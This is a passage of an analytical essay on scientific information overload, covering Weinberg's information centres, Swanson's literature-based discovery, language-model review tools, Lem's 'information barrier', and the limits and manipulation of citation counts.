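Licklider thought the printed page was superb for displaying information, but he complained that it was passive. An engineer who wants to know which alloys melt above a certain temperature and resist seawater may have to find the facts in fifty books, copy them out and compare them herself. Licklider wanted a machine that would do this processing as well as deliver the text, using procedures that the user could specify, watch and revise. He pictured someone asking a question at a screen and seeing an answer.

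This goes a step beyond Bush's memex, which retrieves documents. An answer replaces the documents, so it is already a kind of condensation. The user has to trust that the machine has combined the facts properly and that the facts were right. Licklider restricts the machine to solid literature, so he assumes that somebody has already judged whether the facts are right.

Searchers see only the documents a search returns, so they can miss most of the relevant ones without realizing it. David Blair and M. E. Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested a database of about 40,000 documents that lawyers were using to defend a lawsuit. The lawyers wanted at least 75% of the documents relevant to each question and believed they were getting them. Blair and Maron sampled the documents that the searches had not returned and estimated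 that the lawyers were getting about 20%. The searches missed documents partly because people had used different words for the same accident, calling it an event, an incident or a problem.

### Information centres

The panel Alvin Weinberg chaired for the President's Science Advisory Committee also thought that delivering documents was not enough, but it wanted people to do the rest. Its 1963 report describes a chain in which scientists generate information and write it up, documentalists (specialists in handling technical documents) catalogue, store and distribute it, and users retrieve and apply it. Each step depends on the ones before, so a vague title makes a paper harder for every later searcher to find. The panel therefore asked authors to provide informative titles, abstracts and standard keywords, and not to publish unnecessarily.

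The panel's main remedy for readers was the specialised information centre. Large depositories would be wholesalers of documents, and the centres would be retailers of information. Working scientists at each centre would collect everything published on a narrow subject, such as the properties of atomic nuclei, decide which measurements to trust, and issue tables and critical reviews. The panel insisted on active scientists because selecting data requires judging its validity. The United States already had about 400 centres, and the panel wanted more and better ones, inside laboratories and universities.

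In *Second Thoughts on Scientific Information*, Weinberg (1964) told an audience of librarians that researchers tolerate missing a fifth of the literature, but people expect a centre to find about 99.5% of it and lose confidence in one that doesn't. The Nuclear Data Project at Oak Ridge had recently missed one measurement of the half-life of radium-228, which had appeared in reports from a college of medicine in Utah, and a leading physicist had pointed it out.

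Weinberg thought theorists condensed the literature even better than centres did. Before Mendeleev devised the periodic table, a chemist had to remember separately that the hydroxides of lithium, sodium, potassium, rubidium and caesium are strong bases. Afterwards, a chemist only had to remember that the metals in Group I form strong bases. A good theory also lets people predict how untested substances will behave, which a list of results can't do. Weinberg admitted that this worked best in physics, less well in chemistry and biology, and hardly at all in the social sciences. Centres were supposed to help where theory was weak, by gathering enough data for somebody to notice a pattern.

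Weinberg's favourite evidence was the shell model, which explains why nuclei with certain numbers of protons or neutrons are especially stable. Maria Goeppert Mayer and Hans Jensen shared a Nobel Prize for it, and Weinberg credited the data that Katharine Way had collected at the Nuclear Data Project. He may have been right, but the example is weak evidence for the value of centres. Mayer and Jensen published the model in 1949, when by Weinberg's account the project was about a year old. Way had been collecting nuclear data since the war, so her contribution looks more like the work of one knowledgeable person than of an organisation.

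#### Half a theorist's time

The panel's calculation that a theorist should divide his time equally between creating results and digesting and communicating them came with a further claim, that the answer hardly depended on the numbers the panel fed in. It published no equations. A very simple model behaves the same way, though. Let t be the share of his time that a theorist spends on other people's work. Suppose his output is proportional to the time he has left, 1 − t, and also to what he has absorbed, which is proportional to t. Then

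output = k t(1 − t)

and this is largest at t = 1/2, whatever the constant k.

The answer depends on the model. If the first papers a theorist reads help him more than later ones, what he absorbs might grow as t^a, with a less than 1. The best share of time to spend reading is then a/(1 + a), which is one third when a = 1/2. Even a third of the working week is a lot of reading, and the panel's practical point was that most scientists were reading too little.

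#### What became of the centres

The panel concluded that mechanisation could become important but not all-important. It thought that spending up to $50 million on automating the Library of Congress could be worthwhile. But a reader could absorb only so much, however good the machine, and a system clogged with irrelevant documents would be less likely to find the right one.

Weinberg revisited the President's Science Advisory Committee report in a 1988 lecture. The number of centres had fallen from 400 to about 100 by 1980, while the number of online databases had risen from 400 in 1979–80 to 3,699 in 1988, although most were legal or financial. He said the panel had greatly underestimated the computer and that its faith in centres had been "rather naive". He explained that in 1962 its members could not conceive of computers condensing the literature with little or no human help.

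He attributed this to a committee's attempt to impose a kind of organisation that scientists had not asked for. The librarian Joan Mavis had made a similar objection in 1963, writing that scientists who were capable in their specialty had neither the time nor the interest to be the nation's information specialists. The physicist I. I. Rabi, who sat on the advisory committee, had responded to the subject with "Humph--Librarian's work". The plan relied on gifted scientists spending their careers condensing other people's results, so it needed them to think more highly of that work than Rabi did. Review journals were more successful, perhaps because a scientist can write one review and then return to research.

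Weinberg also worried that if data were too easy to get, researchers might spend their time absorbing them and have too little left to think about what they mean. He pointed out that physicists had discovered relativity and quantum mechanics long before there were online databases. But almost everything else discovered before 1960 was also discovered without them, so this doesn't show whether databases would have slowed physicists down.

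### When a system saves attention

Herbert Simon's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) gives a test for all such schemes. An information-processing system (a computer or a new department, for example) reduces demands on the rest of an organisation's attention only if it absorbs more information previously received by others than it produces, that is, if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks".

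Weinberg gave the example of someone who wanted the magnetic properties of silver nuclei. They could find about sixteen articles and spend three or four hours going through them. The physicist Ingmar Lindgren had already compiled the values for seven isotopes in a table, where finding them took a few seconds.

Suppose 50 physicists a year need these values. Without the table, they together spend about 175 hours. If the compiler takes 40 hours to read the papers and make the table, and each user needs five minutes with it, the total falls to 44 hours. With only 10 users, the total would be slightly higher with the table (41 hours) than without it (35 hours). If all 50 distrust the table and go back to the sixteen articles anyway, the total rises to 219 hours.

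In general, let n people each spend r hours on the original papers. With the new system, each spends s hours on its output and c hours checking it, and the people who run the system work w hours. It saves time overall if

n(r − s − c) > w

Simon's condition covers only the left-hand side, because it concerns everyone outside the system. The right-hand side was large for Weinberg's centres, whose staff were scarce and expensive. A computer program can make w very small, and then the result depends mostly on c.

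The words "that others previously received" in the condition also matter. A service might summarise 300 papers that nobody in a department would have read, and send all 50 members a digest that takes an hour to read. It would absorb a great deal and write little, yet add 50 hours of reading in total, though the members may learn something worth the time.

A memex trail meets the condition only if its recipient would otherwise have read more documents to find the useful ones. The control room at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor core partly melted in 1979, fell far short of it. In the 1988 lecture Weinberg described how lights, bells and announcements swamped the operators. They also didn't know that nearly identical but milder accidents had already happened at two other plants, which was the information they most needed. Better retrieval beforehand would have helped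 them learn of those accidents, but only condensing the signals could have helped with the overload.

Simon's condition concerns only the volume of information, so a table of wrong values would meet it as well as Lindgren's table does. It is also necessary to ask whether anyone has assessed the validity of what went into a table.

### Results that nobody had put together

Both remedies require the reader to know what to ask for. Weinberg told his librarians about hydrologists who did not know this. For years they had used an equation for fluid flow that left out an important term. Hydrodynamicists knew the correct equation, but the two groups rarely spoke. A centre for hydrology could have collected every paper in its field without discovering the mistake.

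Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, looked for a more hopeful version of the same gap. If one literature shows that A affects B, and another shows that B affects C, then together they suggest that A affects C, even if no one has read both. He called such conclusions undiscovered public knowledge. His best-known example is in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). In Raynaud's syndrome, blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. The inference has three parts:

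1. Papers on Raynaud's reported that patients' blood tended to be unusually viscous, that their platelets clumped together easily and that their vessels constricted too readily.
2. Papers on dietary fish oil reported that it made blood less viscous, reduced clumping of platelets and made vessels less prone to constrict.
3. Fish oil might therefore help people with Raynaud's. The two groups of researchers hardly ever cited each other, and Swanson found no one who had published the suggestion.

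This kind of reasoning can easily go wrong. Paracetamol lowers fever, and pneumonia causes fever, but paracetamol doesn't cure pneumonia. Thick blood might likewise be a by-product of Raynaud's or have nothing to do with the attacks. Swanson presented the idea as a hypothesis for doctors to test.

In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) randomly gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil, without telling patients or doctors which, and then exposed them to cold. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, those on fish oil went about 47 minutes before an attack, up from 31 at the start. In 5 of the 11 who had suffered an attack in the first test, the researchers could no longer provoke one, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

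The trial weakly supports Swanson. If fish oil did nothing, chance would produce a split at least as favourable as 5 of 11 against 1 of 9 about one time in eight. The improvement in cold tolerance is better evidence, but it comes from only a few people.

As a general method, this produces too many pairs to consider. If a disease has 50 known features and 50 substances affect each of them, there are up to 2,500 pairs for that disease alone. Swanson and his colleague Neil Smalheiser later wrote software that listed the terms two literatures had in common and left a person to pick out the promising ones. Software like this adds to what people have to read, so it fails Simon's condition by design. Its only justification is that some of the suggestions are good, and only trials like the one with fish oil can establish which ones are.

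### Reviews that fell behind

Medicine came closest to building the centres that the 1963 panel wanted. Like the staff of a centre, people who write systematic reviews judge the studies they collect, grading each trial for risk of bias, meaning flaws in its design or conduct that could distort the result. Cochrane, an international non-profit founded in 1993, has published thousands of these reviews.

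In 2010, Hilda Bastian, Paul Glasziou and Iain Chalmers concluded in *Seventy-Five Trials and Eleven Systematic Reviews a Day: How Will We Ever Keep Up?* that only a minority of trials had been included in an up-to-date review. At the rates in the title, reviews could cover every new trial if each included about seven, but only if teams chose different questions and kept their reviews current.

Systematic reviews often address the same questions. John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist, argued in *The Mass Production of Redundant, Misleading, and Conflicted Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses* (2016) that there were probably more new reviews of trials each year than new randomised trials. He guessed that, by his own strict standards, about 3% of meta-analyses, which are reviews that pool results statistically, were both sound and clinically useful. The duplication is well established,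 and it cancels out the time that reviews are meant to save. A doctor who finds ten reviews of one treatment has to compare them, and researchers now write reviews of reviews to help.

### Condensation by language model

Language models make it easy to do what the panel could not imagine a computer doing. OpenScholar, which Asai, He and colleagues presented in 2024 and published in *Nature* in 2026, is a good example because its developers explained how it works and tested it against experts. It searches passages from 45 million open-access papers, ranks them by relevance to the user's question and gives the highest-ranked ones to a language model, which drafts an answer with citations. The model then generates feedback on its draft, searches again to fill gaps and revises. A last step checks whether the cited passages support the sentences that cite them.

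Experts compared answers from AI systems with answers written by other experts. They preferred the answers from a small version of OpenScholar 51% of the time, and those from a version built on OpenAI's GPT-4o 70% of the time. They preferred the answers from GPT-4o without the search system only 32% of the time, and 78–90% of its citations were to papers that do not exist. The experts seem to have valued coverage, since OpenScholar's answers tended to be longer than the human ones.

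Replacing dozens of papers with an answer of a few hundred words clearly meets Simon's condition, if the user would have read at least some of those papers and doesn't now have to check every citation. OpenScholar does much less to help the user judge whether a finding is valid. Its last step checks that a paper contains a claim. A careful answer in 2020 could have accurately cited the Marseille group for the statement that hydroxychloroquine reduced the virus, and that step would not have caught the missing patients.

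Summaries can also leave out the limits that made a claim true. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked 4,900 summaries from ten models for changes such as turning "the treatment reduced pain in these patients" into "the treatment reduces pain". The odds of such a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. This would matter to the physiotherapist, because a trial in patients aged 60 may not apply to a patient aged 90.

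#### Automating the systematic review

The most ambitious claims are for otto-SR, a system that uses language models to select studies for a systematic review and extract their data. Cao, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. It selected 96.7% of the relevant studies and rejected 97.9% of the rest, while pairs of human reviewers selected 81.7% and rejected 98.1%.

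At those rates, if a search returned 10,000 records, of which 100 were relevant, the system would find about 97 of the 100 and also let through 208 irrelevant ones. Less than a third of the records it approved would belong in the review, about the same proportion as for the human pairs, who would find 82 and let through 188. But a reviewer would have only 305 papers to look at instead of 10,000, and missing a relevant study does more damage than having to discard an extra one. Neither the system nor the human pairs would reach the 99.5% that Weinberg thought a centre's users would demand.

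Cao and colleagues also reproduced and updated the 12 reviews in one issue of the Cochrane Library. This took two days, and they estimated that it would have taken one person 12 years. At the 1,110 hours per review that Borah and colleagues cited, it would have taken closer to seven years. For a typical review, the system missed none of the original studies and found two eligible ones that the original authors had apparently overlooked. With the new studies included, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it.

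The people who built otto-SR ran these tests, and the human figures depend on which reviewers they chose for comparison. The accuracy figures show that the system can pick out eligible studies and copy their numbers correctly, but an eligible study may still be badly done. If one of the newly found trials was poor, the updated result could be worse than the old one.

Grading trials for bias is closer to a judgement of validity, and the evidence on how well language models do it conflicts. Lai, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials With Large Language Models*, had two chatbots grade 30 trials and counted 84.5% and 89.5% of their assessments as correct. Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, compared one model's overall grades for 100 trials with those of Cochrane's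 reviewers and found that they agreed on 41%, not much better than chance. The second team used a more complicated grading scheme, on which human reviewers also often disagree. Both teams tested models from 2023, so neither result reliably shows what current models can do.

In late 2025, Cochrane and three other organisations that produce reviews set out a joint position that allows authors to use artificial intelligence if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour. Authors must report any use in which a tool makes or suggests a judgement, and they remain responsible for the result.

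For an author, that responsibility means checking the extracted data. Otto-SR extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for the human reviewers. At those rates, in a review that took 30 pieces of data from each of 20 trials, Otto-SR would make about 41 errors out of 600 and people would make about 122. Otto-SR's version is the better starting point, but its errors aren't marked, so an author who wants to find them all has to check all 600 pieces of data against the trials.

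## Stanisław Lem's argument that science is a channel of limited capacity

An author who checks 600 pieces of data against the original trials is still doing much of a review by hand. Bush, Licklider and Weinberg all assumed that somebody would do this work, and looked for ways to make it quicker. In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), Lem considered what would happen when nobody was left to do it. He wrote the book in 1963 (according to his official website, lem.pl), the same year as the Weinberg panel's report. He concluded that the only complete solution would be a science that develops and tests theories without anyone reading them.

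### The channel and the barrier

In information theory, a channel such as a telephone line can carry only so much information per second. Lem treated science as the channel through which a civilisation learns about the world. His argument has five steps:

1. The channel's capacity depends on the number of scientists, because each of them can investigate only so much.
2. Discoveries lead to further discoveries, so more scientists produce more information and also find more that needs investigating.
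3. A civilisation keeps up by recruiting more scientists, much as a telephone company adds lines. The new recruits start the cycle again.
4. The number of scientists therefore grows exponentially, and faster than the population.
5. Eventually there is nobody left to recruit, and science can no longer absorb the information coming towards it.

Lem called this limit the information barrier, or the megabyte bomb. He worried about phenomena that nobody studies, whereas Weinberg's panel worried about papers that the right people never read. Scientists have always missed things they had no reason to suspect, but beyond the barrier they would also have too few people to study things they knew needed studying. Lem compared scientists to a line of people advancing into widening ground. Newcomers fill the gaps at first, but the line gets thinner when they stop coming.

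Lem argued that a civilisation can't simply accept leaving some things unstudied, because it needs new knowledge to survive. People who burn coal must learn to use another source of energy before the coal runs out. If coal and oil had run out at the end of the nineteenth century, he argued, people probably wouldn't have developed atomic power by the middle of the twentieth. This is a good reason to keep doing research on energy, but it doesn't show that a civilisation needs the whole of science to keep doubling.

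Lem's dates are less reliable than his reasoning. He predicted that, at the rate of growth when he was writing, everyone on Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years. But he also wrote that the number of scientists doubles every ten years. Fifty years allows only five doublings, so one person in 32 would already have had to be a scientist. If the true figure was one in a thousand, reaching everyone would have taken a century, even with no growth in population. Elsewhere he expected exponential growth to end between 1994 and 2034, 30 to 70 years after he wrote. Price had already pointed out that it has to end at some point.

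The first step of the argument is the easiest to doubt. An astronomer with an automated telescope can record far more in a night than one with a notebook, so the channel's capacity can grow without more scientists. Good theories also increase it, as Weinberg's example of the periodic table shows. Lem understood this, and described a theory as what remains when scientists ignore most of the variables in a phenomenon. But he thought that in practice each scientist was discovering less.

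### How many scientists a discovery takes

According to Lem, the number of scientists doubles every 10 years and the number of discoveries every 30. After 60 years there are 64 times as many scientists and 4 times as many discoveries, so each discovery takes 16 times as many people. If N is the number of scientists and D the number of discoveries, his figures mean that

D is proportional to N^(1/3)

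and doubling the number of discoveries therefore takes eight times as many scientists. Discoveries per scientist halve every 15 years.

These figures depend on what counts as a discovery, and Lem was strict. He wrote that not one of the dissertations gathering dust in university archives had led to a useful result. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, avoided the problem by measuring economic and technical growth instead. They treated growth as the product of two terms:

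growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so by this measure research productivity has fallen to less than an eighteenth of what it was. They reported the same general pattern of rising research effort and falling productivity in various industries, products and firms. In a passage quoted in Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation*, they estimated that research productivity halves every 13 years for the American economy as a whole.

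That is close to Lem's 15 years, but Lem counted discoveries, whereas Bloom and colleagues measured percentage growth. By their measure, going from two thousand transistors to four thousand counts the same as going from two billion to four billion. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, it rises about a millionfold in forty years. The last doubling adds about 524,000 times as many transistors as the first, with 18 times as many researchers, so measured by transistors added, each researcher has become about 29,000 times as productive.

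*Should-Read*, a commentary published by the think tank Equitable Growth, makes a similar objection, asking why percentage growth should be the benchmark. Percentage growth is a sensible benchmark for judging how fast living standards will rise, but it can't show that researchers achieve less than they used to in any other sense.

The essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* accepts the finding but denies that it means growth must stop. By the formula, the growth rate stays constant as long as the number of researchers rises as fast as their productivity falls. Lem expected that the number of researchers would not keep up. If it stopped rising and productivity kept halving every 13 years, growth of 2% a year would fall to 1% after 13 years and 0.5% after 26. The real decline would probably be slower, because a fixed number of researchers would use up the easier ideas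 more slowly than a growing number would.

Bloom and colleagues' results therefore support Lem's view that progress depends on continually recruiting researchers, but they don't establish that overload is the cause. Productivity could fall because the remaining problems are harder, because teams repeat each other's work or because researchers spend longer learning what is already known. Better retrieval would do little about the difficulty of the remaining problems.

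### The lottery

A civilisation that ran short of scientists would have to decide which fields to abandon, and Lem thought it might easily choose wrongly. He compared science to a lottery with a million tickets, of which a thousand win. A group that buys every ticket gets every prize, but if it buys only half, he wrote, it may have no winning ticket.

That is possible, but if the group picks its half at random, the chance is less than one in 10^300. Each winning ticket has about an even chance of being in the other half, so the chance that all of them are is roughly (1/2)^1000. The group should expect about 500 winners, and would almost always have between 450 and 550.

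Lem's fear of losing every valuable discovery is realistic only if those discoveries are concentrated in a few fields. If they were all in one field, a civilisation that dropped half its fields at random would have an even chance of losing them all. If they were spread over ten fields, the chance would be about one in a thousand. But Lem also described discoveries as accidents, like genetic mutations, which suggests that they are scattered. In that case, giving up half of science would be a serious loss, but about half of the discoveries would still be made.

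Governments don't choose fields at random, so it matters whether the fields they neglect contain more than their share of important discoveries. Lem complained that rocketry and atomic physics were attracting so many experts that other fields suffered. His examples of unexpected success, such as penicillin and X-rays, show that important discoveries can come from surprising places, but not that they are more common in neglected fields. To find out, someone would have to decide how to count discoveries, then compare the number per scientist in neglected and crowded fields.

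Lem's own figures suggest a better argument against abandoning fields. If two fields are equally promising and discoveries in each grow with the cube root of its staff, dividing scientists equally between them would produce 2 × (1/2)^(1/3), or about 1.6, times as many discoveries as putting everyone in one field. An additional scientist would add more discoveries in the neglected field because it is less crowded, even if it is no more promising.

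A discovery may also need results from several fields. Arthur Cayley invented the algebra of matrices decades before Werner Heisenberg found a use for it in quantum mechanics. If a discovery depends on future results from three different fields, and half of all fields close at random, the chance that it remains possible is only about one in eight. Both arguments favour keeping a few scientists in many fields, which is much cheaper than fully staffing them all.

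### Win, draw or defeat

Lem described the crisis as a game between civilisation and nature, with three possible results.

In a defeat, the civilisation abandons one field after another. It might learn to protect itself from changes in its star but have no defence against epidemics. Early cuts become harder to reverse, and the government may have to limit births or people's choice of profession. Lem called this outcome speciation, because civilisations that kept different fields would diverge as species do.

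In a draw, the civilisation stops trying to keep up with nature. It encloses itself in an artificial world with enough energy to last millions of years, and relies on what happens there. It no longer needs to absorb everything it could learn about the universe outside.

To win, it has to create a channel whose capacity can grow without limit. Lem thought an army of artificial scientists would only postpone the crisis, because science would be organised as before and their number could not increase forever either. If the need for scientists doubles every ten years, a thousand times as many would delay the crisis by about a century, and a million times as many by two. By the cube-root rule, a thousandfold increase in scientists would bring only ten times as many discoveries.

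A century is a long postponement, though, and any alternative Lem might propose would also have physical limits. He also assumed that the need for scientists would keep doubling. A more immediate problem is that the artificial scientists would write papers. If people still had to judge those papers, the shortage of researchers would become a shortage of peer reviewers long before the world ran out of artificial scientists.

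Oris' *dilemma of information overload* summarises a later essay in which Lem asks whether the information bomb has now reached a technical barrier as well as a human one. *Who Created the World(s) and How?* (Sierotowicz, 2025) discusses Lem's novella *Professor A. Dońda*, in which information is equivalent to mass and energy and a physical barrier limits how much of it can build up. That barrier comes from an invented law of physics, not a shortage of scientists, so the story doesn't strengthen the case for the original barrier.

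### Breeding theories

One route to a win was the intelligence amplifier, an idea of the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. It would multiply a person's intelligence as a crane multiplies strength, by selecting good ideas from an enormous number of random ones. Ashby calculated that the moving molecules in each cubic centimetre of air spell out the binomial theorem in binary code several hundred thousand times a second. The theorem can't be learned this way because it is mixed with a vast amount of nonsense, and all the difficulty lies in selecting ideas once generating them takes no effort.

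Lem preferred what he called information farming, which would get information from nature without passing it through any brain, human or electronic. He took the idea from biology. A fertilised egg develops into an animal without anyone writing down the chemistry, and evolution improves animals without understanding them. He imagined doing the same with theories:

1. Scholars choose a phenomenon and decide which of its variables matter.
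2. Chemists make trillions of large molecules, called carriers, which grow and change in ways meant to match the phenomenon. The state of each carrier amounts to a prediction.
3. A device called a sieve measures the phenomenon and records its actual state in other molecules. Carriers that match them stick, as antibodies do to their targets, and go on to the next sieve. The rest are discarded.
4. The survivors are a working model of one phenomenon. Other farms do the same for related phenomena.
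5. A second generation of carriers then models the first, with different carriers leaving out different variables. Those that leave out something important make wrong predictions and fail. Those that survive contain only what the related phenomena have in common, which Lem regarded as a theory.

The process can continue upwards, producing theories about classes of theories. Lem called it an inverted tree of evolution, because evolution starts with one kind of cell and ends with millions of species, whereas the farm starts with many phenomena and ends with a few general laws.

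Lem admitted that he didn't know how to build a carrier, and compared himself to a man who taught dragon-fighting to a pupil who could never find a dragon. But the method doesn't depend on molecules, so a computer program could generate formulas, test them against measurements and keep the ones that predict best.

### What a user of such a theory would know

People once understood how their tools worked. In a modern society no one person understands every machine, although somebody understands each of them. Lem expected future machines to be black boxes. People would know what went in and what came out, but nobody would know what happened in between. He didn't think this had to be a problem, since people can jump over a ditch without being able to describe the mechanics of jumping. He thought science would eventually produce "predictions stripped of 'explanations'".

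How strongly a farmed theory's correct predictions support it depends on how many theories the farm started with. Suppose the farm starts with a trillion carriers and a worthless one has an even chance of passing each sieve. About 950,000 worthless carriers would remain after 20 sieves, and about 930 after 30. The expected number falls below one only after 40. Thirty correct predictions of this kind would be impressive for a single theory picked in advance, but for a theory from a farm this size they might be due to chance.

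The sieves can also be slow, because new experiments take time. If each sieve needed a new six-month trial of exercise after hip surgery, 40 in a row would take 20 years. Old data would be quicker to use, as long as nobody had already used them to breed the theories. Information farming would therefore save people the work of reading theories, but not the time and expense of testing them.

Even a long record of success is evidence only about the conditions that were tested. In Lem's example, a black box manages an economy and tries to slow population growth. It detects that growth falls when people take a certain medicine for tooth decay, so it recommends the medicine. A board of scientists tests the medicine on animals and finds no effect on fertility. But the medicine alters one gene and a baldness remedy alters another, and fertility falls only when both are altered. The animals never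 took the baldness remedy. The machine has withheld nothing from the board, because it has found only a correlation and has no information about genes.

Someone who understood the cause would have known to test the two medicines together. Gomułka (2017), in *Stanislaw Lem's philosophy of science*, compares Lem with Karl Popper, who argued that science advances by trying to refute its theories. Lem's sieves also refute theories, but they test them only against whatever the phenomenon does next. People who understand a theory can look for the case most likely to prove it wrong. In 1919, for example, astronomers travelled to see a solar eclipse because Einstein's theory predicted how far the Sun would bend starlight. A mathematician who accepts a computer-checked proof before understanding it at least knows that each step follows from the last, but the user of a farmed theory can rely only on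 its track record.

Asking the machine for a simpler version might not help. Lem recalls a fairy tale about a king who wants knowledge and is offered a library carried by a herd of camels, then a hundred volumes on a mule, then a few large books carried by a slave, all of which are too complicated for him. Lem feared that any version of a machine's theory would still be too complicated for people, even after losing parts it needed to work. He may have been too pessimistic, because people often use simplified theories, and a rough version can be useful if its users know how far to trust it.

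Lem also did not think that people could solve the problem by having machines check each other. If two machines give different answers and nobody can follow how either was reached, the person in charge may as well toss a coin. This is true of some decisions, since a government that adopts one economic plan never finds out what the other would have done. It is much less of a problem for predictions, because if two machines give different dates for an eclipse, people can wait and see which is right.

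The most serious objection is that somebody has to choose the criterion for selection. Under Lem's rule, the theory that "expresses the environment most adequately survives". But one theory might predict the weather in a single town very accurately, while another predicts it roughly for the whole world. Which is more adequate depends on what people want to know.

A sieve that selects only for correct predictions would also favour theories that can hardly fail. Lem gave the example "all people are mortal", which is entirely credible and almost worthless. His sieves could test a theory's predictions, which is part of judging its validity, but not its importance. He left some of the judgements about importance to the scholars who select the phenomena and the first variables. They would have less to read than scientists do now, but they would still have to decide what was worth studying, without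 knowing any better than anyone else which subjects would lead to important discoveries.

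## What citation counts and referees' verdicts measure

Lem left people to decide which subjects were worth studying. Scientists face a smaller version of that decision whenever they choose what to read, fund or publish. Because nobody has time to assess every paper from scratch, they rely on proxies, measurable stand-ins for validity or importance. The two most common are the number of later papers that cite a paper and the verdict of its referees. Developers of machines that evaluate research use the same two proxies to train and test their programs.

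### An index that runs forwards in time

The citation count began as a by-product of a search tool. Eugene Garfield (1955), in *Citation Indexes for Science*, complained that scientists went on citing "fraudulent, incomplete, or obsolete data" because they had never seen the criticisms. Suppose a journal publishes a paper in 1950 and then, in 1952, a note pointing out a mistake in it. The paper can't cite the later note, so someone who finds the paper may never learn of the mistake.

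Garfield's remedy was to turn reference lists round. A reference list tells the reader which earlier works a paper cites, whereas a citation index tells the reader which later works cite the paper. He proposed to build one as follows:

1. Give every journal a number, and every article in it another. The physiologist Hans Selye's 1946 paper on how the body adapts to stress became 11123a-687.
2. Go through the reference list of each new article and record every work that it cites.
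3. Sort these records by the cited work. Under 11123a-687, a reader would find the code of each article that cites Selye, with a letter to show whether it is a review, an abstract or an original article.

American lawyers had used an index of this kind, Shepard's Citations, since 1873 to find later decisions that affected a case. Garfield thought a scientific version would be worth the labour even if it only reduced the citing of poor data. He expected its success to depend on fast machines for sorting the entries, so his paper is an early proposal for machine-assisted evaluation, in which machines would help readers find criticism of a paper and readers would judge whether it was right.

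A citation index also avoids the problem of vocabulary. Garfield was designing a device to copy print and wanted to know whether anyone had thought of adapting RCA's reading aid for the blind. He found a reference to the aid in the last paragraph of an article on information theory, where no subject indexer would have noted it. He argued that every author who cites a work is in effect indexing it, so authors could serve as "an army of indexers". When he checked more than 500 articles in one journal, he found 23 that cited Selye's paper on adaptation. The main medical index listed none of them under "Adaptation".

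The panel that Weinberg chaired for the President's Science Advisory Committee endorsed the citation index in 1963, calling it a powerful but little-used tool. The panel liked that the index reflects authors' own views of which articles are related, and predicted that it would change how scientists think about the literature. Garfield's company published the first Science Citation Index the following year.

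The index has worked much better for finding papers than for warning readers about problems in them. Garfield's codes show whether a citing paper is a review or an original article, but not whether it criticizes the paper it cites. The Marseille paper had 3,168 citations before its retraction, and checking each citing paper for criticism would take about 53 hours at a minute per paper.

Even a formal retraction often goes unnoticed. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Some of the citing articles were probably written before the retraction, but that is unlikely to explain most of the other 12,530 passages. Scholars can use a citation index to look for criticism of a paper, as Garfield intended, but most apparently don't.

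### From search tool to score

Garfield also saw that people could count the entries. He suggested that a historian might use them to measure an article's influence, which he called its "impact factor", and thought this would be more informative than counting how many papers a scientist had published. The name later passed from articles to journals. A journal's impact factor for a given year is

citations that year to anything the journal published in the previous two years ÷ number of research articles and reviews it published in those two years

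If a journal published 60 articles in 2024 and 40 in 2025, and papers from 2026 cite its output from those two years 300 times, its impact factor for 2026 is 300/100, or 3.0.

This average can be unrepresentative of almost all the articles. If one of the hundred received 120 of the citations, the other 99 received 1.8 each on average, and many may have received none. An author whose article has no citations can still list the journal's impact factor of 3.0 on a job application. The two-year window also favours fields that move quickly. A replication of the hip trial would probably appear too late for its citation of the original to count.

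Clarivate, which now publishes the index, writes in its timeline of Garfield's career that impact factors became popular as substitutes for the citations a recent paper could expect. It calls their use in evaluating scientists "highly controversial". Impact factors are appealing because the journal's figure is available on the day a paper is published, before the paper has any citations.

Counts for individual papers avoid the problem of averaging, but they depend heavily on the field. Every citation a paper receives comes from another paper, so if a field publishes the same number of papers each year and each cites 40 others from the field, the average paper will eventually collect 40 citations. In a field where each paper cites 15 others, the average is 15. A paper with 25 citations is therefore below average in the first field and well above average in the second, however good it is. The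 average is higher in a growing field, because the later papers that do the citing outnumber the earlier ones.

A count also doesn't distinguish between reasons for citing a paper. A letter attacking the hip trial's randomisation would add one citation to the trial's count, and so would a new trial that relied on its result. Some citations are little more than a courtesy. Garfield found that, of the 23 articles that cited Selye's paper, several never mentioned it in the text and many others referred to it only in general terms.

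A high citation count is some evidence of importance, though it could reflect the fame of the author or the journal. It is much weaker evidence of validity, because most authors who cite a result have not checked it.

### When citations become worth money

Once jobs and journal rankings depend on citations, people have a reason to manufacture them. Suppose the editor of the journal with 300 citations asks for two more references to its recent articles in each of 60 new papers. The total rises to 420 and the impact factor from 3.0 to 4.2, although the research is no better.

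For *Coercive Citation in Academic Publishing*, Wilhite and Fong (2012) surveyed 6,672 researchers in economics, sociology, psychology and business. About one in five said that an editor had pressed them to cite the editor's journal more, without naming any relevant work they had missed. Researchers who felt strongly about the practice may have been more likely to answer, but even a much lower rate would be enough to affect journal rankings.

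An index can easily detect a journal that cites itself too often, so some editors have traded citations with each other instead. In 2013 Thomson Reuters, which then owned the index, withheld impact factors from several journals for this, including four in Brazil. Some companies also sell citations. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Google Scholar is manipulatable* how they posed as a fictional scientist and bought 50 from one. Sellers need papers to put the citations in, and language models have made papers easier to produce.

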